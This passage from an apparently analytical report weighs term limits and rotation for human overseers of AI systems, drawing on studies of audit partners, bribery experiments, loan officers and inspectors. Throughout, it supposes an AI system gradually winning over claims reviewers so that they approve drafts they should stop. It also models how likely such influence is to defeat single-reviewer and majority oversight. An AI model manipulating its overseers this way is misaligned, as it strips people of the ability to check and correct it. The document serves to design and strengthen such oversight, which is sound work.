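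Yu and colleagues regard the drop in comments as a sign that reviewers were looking less closely. That may be right, but better code also needs fewer comments. The study didn't measure code quality, so approvals could have risen because the agents gained influence over reviewers, because reviewers got better at judging when to trust the agents, or because the agents improved. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users give that coding agent more freedom but also interrupt it more often when something looks unusual. Similarly, these users may have become less careful, or better at knowing when to step in.

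*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) offers a weaker hint that agreement with an AI system grows slowly. People discussed news stories with an AI system over a month, and the share of their behaviour that expressed agreement with it rose from 23.0% to 28.5%. They also questioned it slightly more at the end than at the start, so they had not become passive.

### Best tenures in other jobs

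The idea of a rising curve and a falling one dates back to at least 1980. *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (Katz and Allen, 1980) compared 50 project teams at one American company's research site, where managers rated each team's performance on a seven-point scale. Teams whose members averaged less than a year and a half on the project scored 4.29, those averaging between one and a half and five years scored between 4.8 and 4.9, and those averaging longer scored 4.07.

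Katz and Allen fitted a curve to smoothed versions of these scores, 4.89 X^0.27 e^(−0.10X), where X is the team's average tenure in years. They suggest that the rising factor reflects people learning to work together and that the falling exponential factor reflects growing isolation from new ideas. The curve peaks at 2.7 years. If a team replaces a few members at a time, average tenure is half the length of a term, so the peak would correspond to terms of about five and a half years. The study compared different teams at one time rather than following teams as they aged.

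Katz and Allen cite earlier studies of research teams that put the best average tenure anywhere from sixteen months to five years. The best average seems to be longer for company boards. In *Zombie board*, Huang and Hilary (2018) studied 2,222 American firms and found that a firm's value was highest when its outside directors had served about ten years on average. They also found that when a director died suddenly, the firm's shares fell by 1.4% over three days if the death moved the board's average tenure away from the best level, and rose by 1% if it moved the average closer. This makes it more likely that tenure affects value, and not just that struggling firms keep their directors longer.

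Short tenures did more harm at firms that were hard for outsiders to understand (a larger a in the model), and long tenures did more harm where the chief executive was powerful (a larger B). By the same reasoning, overseers would serve longer terms with a complicated AI system and shorter terms with a very persuasive one. But the best average tenure varies more than sevenfold across these studies, so none of the figures can simply be applied to AI.

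### Overseers who return

The model assumes that every replacement is new to the system. An organisation with few qualified people may want to bring back former overseers, who may still be under some of the influence from their earlier term. The cooling-off period between terms should be long enough for most of that influence to fade.

The best evidence on how quickly an AI system's influence fades comes from conversations about British politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the system's immediate effect on people's views remained after a month. In the later study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 15% remained after a typical interval of ten months. Together, these results suggest that after the first month, the remaining effect halves roughly every six months.

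In the slow-influence example, a reviewer who leaves after eighteen months carries an influence of 0.47. If the insurer wants this to fall to 0.05 before the reviewer returns, the cooling-off period would need to be about thirteen months at the rates above. This figure is very uncertain, because the share left after ten months could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 26%, which would put the period between about six months and nearly two and a half years.

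Other kinds of influence may fade differently. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a conversation with an AI system made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the effect was just as large two weeks later. Teng and colleagues note that when people adjust their views to match other people's, the change usually disappears within about three days. Nobody has measured how influence fades after months of daily work with an AI system. That influence may well last longer than the effect of one conversation, especially if the person keeps using similar systems elsewhere.

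Skill also fades during an absence, and this could matter more than the leftover influence. Suppose a reviewer alternates between eighteen months in the post and ten months away, and the leftover influence fades as it did in the political experiments. If they keep all their skill while away, their average value in the post is 0.67, compared with 0.54 for a newcomer. Even with breaks of only one month, it would be 0.61. If they lose all their skill while away, their average value is 0.51 with ten-month breaks and 0.44 with one-month breaks, and the insurer would do better to hire someone new.

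### More overseers, more people exposed

Rotation limits how long an AI system can influence each overseer, but it also exposes more people to that influence. Suppose the system has a 5% chance of influencing any given overseer enough that they would approve something they should stop. If one such person is enough to cause a disaster, the risk with twelve overseers is 1 − 0.95^12, or about 46%. An insurer that kept the same twelve reviewers for five years would face this risk. If it replaced one every three months, 32 people would serve during that time, and the risk would rise to 81%.

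Workplace safety regulators have dealt with a similar problem. Oregon Administrative Rules' *OAR 437-002-2029*, on the toxic metal beryllium, has a clause headed "Prohibition of rotation" alongside its requirements for reducing workers' exposure, presumably to stop employers from lowering each worker's dose by exposing more workers.

Whether rotation raises the risk depends on when people are won over. The calculation assumes that each person has the same 5% chance of being won over however long they serve, as would happen if some people were susceptible and gave in almost at once. If the risk instead grew steadily with time in the post, both arrangements would involve the same total exposure, twelve posts for sixty months, and rotation would not change the chance that somebody was won over. It would still remove that person sooner, which helps if the harm requires many bad approvals but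 not if one is enough.

Under a majority rule, adding people lowers the risk of a bad decision instead of raising it. If seven of the twelve must be won over for a bad decision to pass, and each has an independent 5% chance of being won over, the risk is about one in two million. Even a panel of three reduces the risk from 5% to 0.7%. Former overseers no longer vote, so the larger number of people who pass through the post matters much less.

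Requiring a majority vote protects well only if the system wins over few overseers, and if winning over one doesn't make it more likely to win over others. Nobody has measured how likely a system is to win over a professional overseer. In the closest study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after one conversation with an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human persuader. Changing one's mind about a policy is a much smaller step than approving something dangerous. But if the chance of winning over each overseer were 48%, the system would win over at least one of twelve almost every time and a majority about a third of the time. If the chance were above 50%, a larger panel would be more likely to reach the wrong decision than a smaller one.

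The twelve reviewers also read drafts from the same system, so an argument that persuades one of them may persuade the others. If they always reacted the same way, the risk would be 5% under either rule, and twelve overseers would protect the insurer no better than one.

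## Rotating auditors: rules and measured results

Much of the large-scale evidence on rotation comes from company auditing. An auditor is an outside accountant who checks the accounts a company publishes for investors. The company usually chooses and pays its own auditor, so it can dismiss its overseer.

An auditor has a financial reason to keep the client happy. An audit firm often charges a new client little, spends many hours learning its business and recovers the cost in later years. If the client leaves after an argument over the accounts, the firm loses those later profits. Familiarity can weaken an auditor's scepticism even when money plays no part. The accountant in charge gets to know the executives, trusts their explanations and repeats last year's checks. The executives also learn which areas the auditor overlooks, and Biswas, Carey and Fu (2025) point out in *Do Audit Partner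 Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* that this gives managers more freedom to distort the figures there.

But an auditor who knows the client also does a better audit. A newcomer to a multinational company may not know which of its thousands of transactions are unusual. Biswas and colleagues cite a study based on 178 interviews with American auditors, who thought they needed up to three years to understand a new client fully. If the auditors were right, the learning time *a* in the previous section's model would be about a year, so a term limit would help only against slow influence.

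### Changing the partner or changing the firm

Partner rotation replaces the lead partner, the senior accountant who runs an audit, with a colleague from the same firm, while most of the staff, the working papers and the methods stay. Firm rotation replaces all of these at once. For the insurer with twelve claims reviewers, partner rotation would be like changing the head of the team, and firm rotation would be like giving the whole job to another contractor.

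| | Limit for the lead partner | Limit for the audit firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5 years, then 5 years away | None |
| European Union | 7 years, then 3 years away | 10 years, or up to 20 if the company invites competing bids |
| Italy | 7 years (6 until 2013) | 9 years |
| South Africa | 5 years, then 2 years away | None, since a court struck down a 10-year limit in 2023 |

American accountants adopted partner rotation in the 1970s, after Congress had investigated the profession. According to *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), partners could originally serve a client for seven years, then had to spend two years away from it. After the energy company Enron collapsed and brought down its auditor, Arthur Andersen, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cut the limit to five years. The five-year limit applies to both the lead partner and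 the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work.

The US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, considered requiring companies to rotate audit firms but had dropped the idea by early 2014, after opposition in Congress. The EU made firm rotation mandatory in Regulation 537/2014, which took effect in June 2016. Its limit is ten years, extendable to twenty, which is much weaker than the six years originally proposed (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020, *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule*).

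In 2017, South Africa's audit regulator published a ten-year limit on how long a firm could audit the same company, to take effect in April 2023. It argued that some firms had audited the same company for between 80 and 114 years, and that the finance chiefs who influence the choice of auditor often came from the same few firms. In *East Rand Member District of Chartered Accountants v Independent Regulatory Board* (2023), the Supreme Court of Appeal set the rule aside. It held that the law allowed the regulator to set standards of competence and conduct, but not to limit which firm a company may appoint. The judges did not decide whether rotation improves audits. CFO South Africa's *No more MAFR!* reports that 91% of listed companies had already changed firms by the time of the ruling. *A lost opportunity to reaffirm and strengthen the powers* (Kgwete, 2026) argues that the court gave too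 little weight to the regulator's duty to protect the public.

### Measuring an auditor's independence

An auditor's independence is a state of mind, so researchers have to infer it from the company's accounts and the auditor's report on them. The most common measure uses accruals, the differences between a company's profit and the cash it has received and paid. For example, a company counts a sale towards this year's profit even if the customer pays next year. Many accruals depend on estimates, such as how many customers will never pay, and managers can distort these estimates to change the reported profit.

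Researchers predict what a company's accruals should be and call the rest abnormal. Horton and colleagues use working capital, which is roughly what a company has in stock and unpaid invoices minus its own unpaid bills. One of their measures is

|WC(this year) − WC(last year) × sales(this year) / sales(last year)|

Suppose a company had working capital of €20 million last year and its sales grew by 10%. The formula predicts €22 million. If the actual figure is €27 million, the abnormal part is €5 million, which the researchers divide by the company's total assets to compare companies of different sizes. A high figure counts as a sign of a poor audit, but this company may just have made a large delivery in December. Abnormal accruals reflect the business and its managers as well as the auditor, who can only object to what the managers have done.

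Restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, are closer to proof that something went wrong, but their timing is easy to misread. If a new partner finds in 2012 that the 2010 accounts were wrong, the new partner has caught an error the old one missed. A study that counts restatements by announcement date will therefore show a rise just after a good rotation. Restatements also leave out errors that nobody found.

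A third measure is how often auditors issue critical opinions, such as a warning that a company may not survive the year. A more independent auditor should be more willing to issue such a warning. But as Gipper and colleagues note, auditors may also issue warnings to protect themselves against lawsuits, and companies in trouble warrant more warnings whoever the auditor is.

All of these measures also combine the effects of an auditor's independence and knowledge of the company. If a new partner is more sceptical than the old one but understands the company less well, the two changes may cancel out and leave the accounts looking the same. Finding no change in audit quality after a rotation therefore doesn't show that independence stayed the same.

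### New partners at the same firm

The two largest studies of partner rotation found almost no effect. Gipper and colleagues used confidential data from the US regulator on 3,333 clients of the six largest audit firms between 2008 and 2014. The data covered about 17,900 client-years (one client in one year) and included 3,852 partner rotations. Audit quality did not decline over a partner's five-year term on any of their measures, which included abnormal accruals, fraud scores and the regulator's own inspection findings. The sample was large enough to detect a change in total accruals of 0.07% of a company's assets per year of the partner's term, so they would probably have detected a sizeable average effect on accruals.

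Companies did announce more restatements in the two years after a rotation, as one would expect if new partners noticed errors that their predecessors had missed. But Gipper and colleagues see little support overall for the idea that a fresh look helps.

Biswas and colleagues studied 25,756 client-years of Australian listed companies from 2004 to 2023, including many small companies and small audit firms that are missing from the American data. After a compulsory rotation, abnormal accruals as a share of assets were 0.007 higher in the new partner's first year than in the old partner's last year. The sample average was 0.192, and the margin of error for the change runs from a fall of about 5% of that average to a rise of about 13%. The figures stayed flat for the rest of the new partner's term.

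Smaller studies disagree with one another. Lennox, Wu and Zhang used Chinese government records of the corrections that auditors required before companies published their accounts, a more direct measure of auditors' work than accruals. Auditors required more corrections in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. The departing partner may have wanted to fix mistakes before a colleague found them. An American study by Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans also found that more past errors were discovered after rotations.

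Kuang and colleagues reported unfavourable results from 171 compulsory rotations in the United States. Robert Whited, one of the researchers, told CFO Dive that they saw no improvement in the first year or two, and some evidence that serious misstatements became more likely. Litt and colleagues, also studying American audits, found lower quality in a new partner's first two years. They had no record of when partners changed, so they assumed that each had served the full five years. That assumption is often wrong, since 38% of the rotations in the regulator's data came early. In Taiwan, Chi and colleagues found that companies with a compulsory rotation in 2004 had worse accounts than they had a year before, but no worse than companies without one.

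China and Taiwan both require two partners to sign each audit. Horton and colleagues point out that only one of them rotated in the Chinese cases, whereas both had to rotate in Taiwan. The Chinese companies kept one partner who knew them, which may help explain their better result. Gipper and colleagues also found that replacing the lead and review partners together in the United States caused more disruption than an ordinary rotation. The companies that replaced both may already have had problems, but the pattern supports staggered replacement, as in the insurer's plan to change one reviewer every three months.

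Audit firms also work to prevent a bad first year. Gipper and colleagues found that total audit hours and the lead partner's own hours were highest in the first year after a rotation and then fell. For large and complicated clients, the new partner often shadows the old one before taking over. Part of the cost of rotation is therefore extra hours rather than worse accounts, and an organisation that rotated its overseers without paying for those hours might get a worse result than the American audit firms did.

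Hours may have fallen later in the term because the partner became more efficient or because the partner became less careful. The fall in comments that Yu and colleagues saw among people reviewing AI-written code is ambiguous in the same way. Here the quality measures suggest efficiency, because they didn't get worse as the hours fell.

### What a term limit hides

Neither of the two large studies has data on partners who stay for ten or fifteen years, because the law forbids them from staying that long. Biswas and colleagues conclude that the five-year limit maintains audit quality. Their results are equally consistent with the limit making no difference, because partners might have kept doing good work for much longer without it.

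Evidence from before the limit is more useful on this point. Carey and Simnett studied Australian audits from the years when partners could stay indefinitely, and found lower quality where a partner had served more than seven years. The difference was limited to smaller audit firms. If familiarity takes that long to do harm, a five-year limit would prevent the harm, and later studies would not detect it. But Carey and Simnett compared partners who had stayed with partners who had not, and the two groups may have had different kinds of clients.

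Many partners also rotate before the limit requires it. Of the 6,740 Australian rotations within the same firm, 77% happened before the partner reached five years. Partners rotate early because they retire, are promoted or move to other clients.

Early departures also complicate comparisons of audits before and after a change of partner. In the American data, accounts issued in the year before an early rotation were more likely to need correcting later. The pattern was clear only for early rotations without an ordinary explanation, such as retirement or promotion. Some audit firms seem to remove a partner because an audit has gone badly. The next audit will then tend to look better even if the new partner is no more independent.

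The Australian results fit this account. By the third year after a voluntary change of partner, abnormal accruals were 0.020 lower than in the old partner's final year, about a tenth of the average. There was no such improvement after compulsory changes. An insurer that moved its weakest reviewers first would see the same apparent benefit but learn little about whether scheduled rotation works.

### Changing the whole firm

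Italy has limited audit firms to nine years with a client since 1975 and added a limit on partners in 2006, so researchers can compare the two kinds of rotation there. Horton and colleagues studied 1,100 client-years from 2006 to 2012, leaving out voluntary changes. The sample contained 74 rotations of the partner alone and 76 of the partner and firm together.

The accounts were much better in years with a new audit partner. Abnormal working capital accruals were lower by 36% of their average, and two other measures, one of accruals and one of revenue, were lower by 26%. Changing the audit firm as well brought no further benefit, and it reduced the gain on working capital accruals. Share prices also followed reported profits more closely in years with a new partner, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more, but less closely if the firm changed too. When the researchers compared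 each rotation only with the year before it, this difference in investors' reactions disappeared, but the improvement in the accounts remained, at 27% to 33%.

These effects are much larger than the American and Australian studies would suggest. One possible reason is that 40 of the 150 new partners arrived in 2006, when the new limit removed everyone who had already served six years or more. Some of those partners may have served far longer than any later partner could, and replacing them may have helped more than a routine rotation does. Horton and colleagues suggest another reason. An Italian partner may be more willing to correct a colleague's mistakes, knowing that a rival firm will eventually inspect the old work. On this explanation, partner rotation works in Italy because firms must rotate too. Italy never had partner rotation alone, so they could not test the idea.

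Firm rotation by itself has a weak record. Horton and colleagues found no reliable improvement from it in Italy between 1993 and 2004, before partner rotation began. *To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* (2025), a study of South Korea discussed below, reviews research from other countries. Newly appointed firms did worse audits in their early years in the Netherlands and India, and compulsory rotation was associated with higher abnormal accruals in Indonesia. In South Korea, audit fees rose without a clear gain in quality, but companies' cost of raising money from shareholders fell, which may mean that investors thought auditors had become more independent.

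The usual explanation is that a new firm doesn't know its client well in the first year. In Australia, abnormal accruals fell by 0.037, about a fifth of the average, between a new firm's first and second years, and they stayed lower. Biswas and colleagues think the new firms needed a year to learn about their clients. But abnormal accruals were no higher in the new firm's first year than in the old firm's last. Australia requires only partners to rotate, so most of these companies had chosen to change firms, and some may have done so during a bad spell that lasted a year or two. The American data support the usual explanation better, because the regulator's inspectors were more likely to find fault with an audit in the first year after a change of firm.

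### The last years of a term

An overseer who is about to leave might become stricter or lazier. Before 2006, Italian companies appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew the appointment twice. For the first six years, the firm had a reason to please the client because it wanted to be reappointed. In the last three years, it could not be renewed again. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, by Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, used this arrangement to study how audits change over an engagement. According to Horton and colleagues, it found more cautious accounting in the last three years than in the first six.

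This is what one would expect if the hope of renewal had been weakening the auditors' independence, but also if they had simply learned more about the client by then. If renewal is the problem, a single non-renewable term would be better than three short renewable terms of the same total length. If the improvement came from learning, splitting the term makes no difference, and ending it sooner would do harm.

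An auditor with a very short term may have little reason to learn about the client. Italy limits audit firms to nine years with a client and partners to seven, so a firm that keeps its first partner for seven years has only two left for the next. Mazza, Azzali and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizon for Audit Partner and Audit Quality*, found lower audit quality where the partner had the shorter of the two periods. They had predicted this because such a partner gains little from studying the client, picks up too little of what the previous partner knew, and faces too little checking by a successor. An organisation that limits the terms of both its overseers and the contractor that employs them could avoid the problem by making one limit a multiple of the other, such as three years for each overseer and nine for the contractor.

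### Who chooses the successor

When a partner's term ends, the audit firm picks a colleague as the replacement, but when a firm's term ends, the client picks the next firm and may choose one it expects to be lenient. Accountants call this opinion shopping. A company that dismisses a strict auditor without an obvious reason attracts suspicion, but if the law requires a change, the company can look for a more lenient auditor without seeming to.

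*To Hide Behind the Mask of Mandates* tests whether this happened in South Korea between 2000 and 2009. Korean companies had to keep the same audit firm for three years at a time, and from 2006 they also had to change firms after six. Parliament voted in 2009 to repeal the six-year limit. The study first looked at companies that were free to keep their auditor or switch, and estimated how likely each kind of company was to receive a critical opinion under either choice. It then applied these estimates to 7,456 client-years in which the law determined whether the company stayed or switched. If the law required the option that would probably have brought the gentler opinion, the study classed the company as a disguised opinion shopper.

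Among companies that had to keep their auditor, suspected opinion shoppers had about 19% lower odds of receiving a critical opinion than the others, and higher abnormal accruals. Once they were free to choose again, their odds of changing auditors were about 46% lower, perhaps because they were rewarding a lenient firm. The study found no such differences among companies that had to change auditors. This suggests that forced rotation breaks up overly close relationships between companies and auditors, and that forced retention protects them.

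The study infers what a company wanted from a prediction of which auditor would treat it more gently, so the finding that opinion shoppers received fewer critical opinions is partly a product of the method. The difference in accruals is better evidence. Only 494 of the client-years involved forced rotation, compared with 6,962 of forced retention, so the study could easily have missed an effect of rotation. Lee and colleagues (2024) compared Korea's compulsory arrangements with free choice and came to the opposite conclusion, that rotation increased opinion shopping and retention reduced it.

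Rotation also makes more companies look for a new auditor at once. Audit firms compete for these clients, which gives the firms a reason to seem easy to work with. When Korean companies had to change auditors, one large firm built a showroom to demonstrate its audit methods and gave prospective clients tailored presentations.

### From auditors to AI overseers

The main difference between accountants and the insurer's claims reviewers is who pays them. The insurer employs its reviewers and wants them to catch mistakes, so they don't risk losing a client by rejecting a draft, and rotation has no such financial pressure to relieve. Government inspectors are closer to the reviewers in this respect because they don't depend on winning business from those they inspect. A commercial firm that audited an AI company for a fee would face the same pressure as an accounting firm, and would need independence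 rules as well as rotation.

Partner rotation is therefore a better guide to the insurer's case than firm rotation. It doesn't change the audit firm's interest in the fee, so any benefit must come mainly from less familiarity or a fresh look. The two largest studies found little benefit within five years, while the Italian study found a large one. But familiarity with an AI system may not develop in the same way as familiarity with a finance director. An audit partner also completes five annual audits before leaving, while a claims reviewer reads 55,000 drafts in the same time, so there is no particular reason to think the five-year limit is right for AI.

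The evidence on successors applies more directly. If an AI company can choose the replacement whenever an embedded evaluator's term ends, shorter terms will give it more chances to choose someone lenient. Rotation would protect independence only if someone else made that choice. The insurer should therefore choose the claims reviewers' replacements, and the developer should have no say.

The insurer could also measure the results better than audit researchers can. Its rejection rate is as ambiguous as a count of critical opinions, but it can put drafts with known mistakes into the queue and compare how many its new and long-serving reviewers catch. Nobody can plant false accounts in a real audit to test the partner in the same way.

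## Rotating officials and inspectors: experiments and records

An official who doesn't depend on clients for income can still have reasons to go easy on them. Someone may be offering bribes, or the official may want to hide an earlier mistake. Some officials have visited the same place so often that they no longer look closely. Rotation affects each of these problems differently, and researchers have mostly studied them in different occupations.

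### Favours between people who expect to meet again

Neither party to a bribe can go to court if the other breaks the deal. A firm that pays an official before a decision has to trust the official to deliver, and the official's main reason to do so is the prospect of further payments. If another official will handle the firm's next case, that reason disappears.

Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, tested this idea in a laboratory at the University of Bonn, a year after the German government had issued a directive on regular rotation in posts vulnerable to corruption. The 54 participants, mostly students, played thirty rounds of a game, half of them as firms and half as officials. In each round, a firm could pay a fee of 2 talers, the game's currency, to offer an official a bribe of 1 to 9 talers. If the official accepted, she received three times the amount. She then made either an honest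 decision, which gave her and the firm 36 talers each, or a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 and her 30 but cost each of the other 16 people in the session 3 talers. Accepting a bribe also carried a 0.3% chance that both players would lose all their earnings and leave the game. The instructions did not mention bribery.

An official who cared only about money would take the bribe and then decide honestly, because the corrupt decision costs her 6 talers. That decision can still earn her money if the firm will bribe her again only when she makes it. A bribe of 6 talers is worth 18 to her, so she gains if the corrupt decision raises her chance of getting one more such bribe by more than about 33 percentage points. If she will never knowingly deal with the firm again, she has no financial reason to make it.

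Abbink paired firms and officials at random in every round and compared the results with those of 18 pairs from an earlier experiment who had stayed together throughout. With changing partners, the average bribe offered was 44% lower (1.65 talers per round, compared with 2.93), and the share of rounds that ended in a corrupt decision was 67% lower (14.3%, compared with 43.3%).

Officials with changing partners turned down bribes about as often as those with fixed partners, but they were less likely to do what the firm had paid for. Bribe size may explain some of this difference, since firms offered small bribes slightly more often under rotation. When Abbink looked at small and large bribes separately, officials still returned the favour less often under rotation in both groups, but neither difference was statistically clear.

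Rotation did not end corruption even under these conditions. Firms still offered a bribe in a third of the rounds, and about two in five of those offers led to a corrupt decision, even though the official had nothing more to gain. Rotation cannot stop this entirely, because some people return favours even to strangers.

The experiment also tested rotation under the most favorable conditions. Partners changed after every decision and never learned each other's identity, whereas a real official might handle the same firm's cases for years before moving. The job required no knowledge, so new officials were as competent as old ones and, as Abbink points out, the results give no information about the drawbacks of rotation. The comparison pairs, who kept the same partner throughout, had also played in earlier sessions, so participants weren't randomly assigned to fixed or changing partners.

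In later experiments, rotation changed the behaviour of officials more consistently than that of firms. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change how many firms offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer bad decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, officials in both countries were less likely to return a favour to a stranger. German firms seem to have expected this, and offered fewer and smaller bribes.

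Evidence from real offices is much harder to collect. Customs services in some countries move officials between offices at regular intervals, a policy that U4, an anti-corruption research centre, has reviewed. But officials hide bribes, so nobody knows how common they were before or after the policy. Abbink adds that governments usually act after a scandal, when everyone is being more careful anyway. A fall in bribery after rotation began could be due to the rotation or to this extra care.

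### A successor who will see the file

Rotation can also change what people do before they leave. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, studied this using data on 100 loan officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized companies at a large multinational bank in Argentina. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a company and also rated its risk every month. A bad rating could suggest that the officer had recommended a bad loan, so officers had a reason to hide bad loans.

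The bank's policy was that an officer should handle the same company for no more than three years. Officers could anticipate the rotation, but the bank didn't always enforce the limit. A relationship that lasted into its thirty-fourth month had a 58% chance of ending within the next three months.

Ratings ran from 1, the safest, to 5. Officers had to give a 4 or 5 to companies already in default, but could choose 1, 2 or 3 for the rest. By the end of an officer's second year with a company, these choices were almost useless for predicting default. Companies rated 2 were no more likely to default within a year than companies rated 1, after the researchers controlled for other banks' ratings of the same companies. By the end of the third year, with rotation close, companies rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default than companies rated 1. Officers had begun to report bad news,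 and the average rating worsened by 12% of a standard deviation over that year.

Other banks' ratings of the companies did not show the same pattern, and neither did a rating that the bank's computer calculated from financial statements and repayment records, without the officer's judgment. This suggests that the pattern did not come from the companies running into trouble in the third year. The officers' ratings also got worse during the first two years, when they should have improved steadily if the pattern came from officers learning more about their companies.

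The improvement also can't be due to new officers taking a fresh look, because the officers who improved were already in the post. Officers the bank later left in place had changed their ratings in the same way as those it moved, so the threat of being replaced was enough to cause the improvement.

Hertzberg and colleagues also followed the officers' careers to find out why the threat worked. An officer who downgraded a company in the third year later managed about 15% fewer companies. If the officer kept quiet and a successor downgraded the company soon after taking over, the damage to the first officer's career was two to four times as large. Successors' careers did not suffer when they reported bad news in their first six months. The oldest quarter of officers, who had less to prove, did not change their ratings as rotation approached.

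This is better evidence than most audit research because the researchers could check each rating against what happened to the company. It also fits the finding in China that audit partners required more corrections in their last year with a client. But the effect did not last the whole term, since officers became less honest for about two years before becoming more honest for about one. A shorter term might keep the threat of rotation closer, but officers would spend more time learning about new companies. A surprise date might keep the threat equally close throughout the term, but these officers always knew roughly when they would move, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether that would work.

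Rotation can also give people a reason to work less hard. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, agree that fear of what a successor will find disciplines loan officers when there are hard facts to check. But if a decision depends on impressions that nobody can verify, the bank can't tell whether to blame the old officer or the new one when a loan goes wrong, so both have less reason to make an effort. The paper uses records of individual loans to show that rotation can make performance worse.

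If the insurer replaces one of its twelve claims reviewers, the new reviewer gets new drafts and may never open a claim that the old one approved, whereas a new loan officer inherits the same companies. To create the same threat of discovery, the insurer would have to give each new reviewer a sample of their predecessor's decisions to check. It would also need to keep the claimant's file as it stood when the decision was made, so that the new reviewer could tell a careless approval from one that only later turned out badly.

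The prospect of a successor's scrutiny deters reviewers only from approvals they know are doubtful. Someone who passes weak drafts to keep up with the queue knows that a successor might object. But if a reviewer's idea of a fair settlement has gradually shifted towards what the system proposes, the approvals seem right to that reviewer, who would defend them even on the last day before rotation.

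### Fresh inspectors at restaurants and factories

Even honest inspectors may miss things because they have seen the place before. In *A Tale of Repetition*, Jin and Lee (2018) studied restaurant inspections in Florida and found that a new inspector reported 13% to 18% more violations than the previous inspector had on their second visit.

Inspectors differ in how strict they are and in which violations they care about, so a newcomer might report more because they are stricter rather than because they are new. Jin and Lee adjusted for these differences before making the comparison. They attribute the remaining gap mainly to inspectors paying more attention on their first visit to a restaurant than on later ones.

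The restaurant may also have changed between visits. If it fixed what the first inspector complained about, that inspector would rightly find less the next time. But those fixes should lower the newcomer's count too, so they can't easily explain why the count goes back up. A restaurant could instead learn what a particular inspector looks for and neglect everything else, in which case some of the newcomer's extra violations would come from the restaurant's behaviour and not from the old inspector's inattention. Rotation would help in either case.

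The gain from a fresh inspector appears brief. Suppose a newcomer finds 15% more violations than the old inspector on the first visit and no more on later visits. The average gain is then 15% if inspectors swap restaurants after every visit, less than 4% if they swap after four, and 1.5% if they swap after ten. In the earlier model, a gain this brief made rotation harmful because newcomers were still learning the job. Restaurant inspectors avoid that problem because most of what they know applies to every kitchen.

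Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, found a similar pattern in factories that supply large companies. Private auditors check these factories for dangerous or illegal working conditions. In nearly 17,000 audits, they reported fewer violations at factories they had personally visited before. A later summary by Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, gives the number of suppliers as nearly 6,000, or about three audits each, which means that many returning auditors can have visited the same factory only a few times.

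A factory that fixed its problems after its first audit would have fewer violations at the next one, whoever the auditor was. The relevant comparison for rotation is therefore between returning and new auditors at factories that have been audited before. But auditors were not assigned at random, and an audit firm might send returning auditors to factories that give little trouble, which would also lower their violation counts.

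Less experienced and less trained audit teams also reported fewer violations, so rotating overseers by hiring new ones may mean that fewer problems are found. On this evidence, the best inspector is an experienced one who is new to the site. Audits that the factory paid for also found fewer violations, and changing the auditor does not solve that problem.

The restaurant and factory results suggest swapping work among the insurer's twelve reviewers before replacing any of them. A reviewer who has spent a year on motor claims could switch to household claims, where they would know the job but not the patterns in the system's drafts. This might not restore their attention, because the same AI system would still be writing the drafts.

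### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Since the late 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has argued about how long an inspector should stay in one place. Its inspectors used to travel from regional offices and spend only about a quarter of their time at nuclear plants, but in 1978 it began stationing resident inspectors at the plants full time. Resident inspectors work beside the operator's staff every day and often live in the same community, so Congress soon asked whether they would stay objective.

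The limit on their stay has changed repeatedly:

| Year | Longest stay at one plant | Main reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | To protect objectivity |
| 1981 | 5 years | Inspectors were hard to recruit and keep, and objectivity had not been a problem |
| 1984 | No fixed limit | A critical report on compulsory moves |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look and a supply of experienced staff for other offices |
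| From 1998 | 7 years, at first as a pilot | To save on moving costs |
| 2025 | 10 years | Posts were hard to fill |

The critical report, *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983), came from the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It recommended that the NRC encourage moves but not require them. Resident inspectors told GAO that they generally needed one to two years to get to know a plant, because plants differ in design and procedures. Some said that after a couple of years they saw a pattern in faults that had looked isolated at first, and that the pattern led them to deeper problems. A resident who moved every five years would spend a large part of each stay still learning the plant.

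GAO also expected experienced people to quit. The NRC had not yet enforced the five-year limit, so GAO looked at what happened when the agency first ordered regional inspectors to move to the plants. In 1980, the NRC reported losing 17% of its reactor operations inspectors in a year, up from 3.5% the year before. Most of those who left had received notice of a move or had reason to expect one. The NRC estimated that each future move would cost an inspector about $7,700 of their own money.

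As alternatives, GAO suggested giving each resident a new supervisor every three years, having supervisors visit monthly instead of quarterly, and sending residents to other plants for about two weeks at a time. Most of the 21 residents it interviewed liked the last idea. One said it is hard to judge whether a plant is clean enough without seeing other plants.

The report found no sign that inspectors losing their objectivity was a serious problem, but noted that the NRC had limited ways of testing for it, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence. Canada's record is also weak evidence. It had kept two inspectors at each plant for about twenty years without requiring them to move, and had not identified any who had lost their objectivity.

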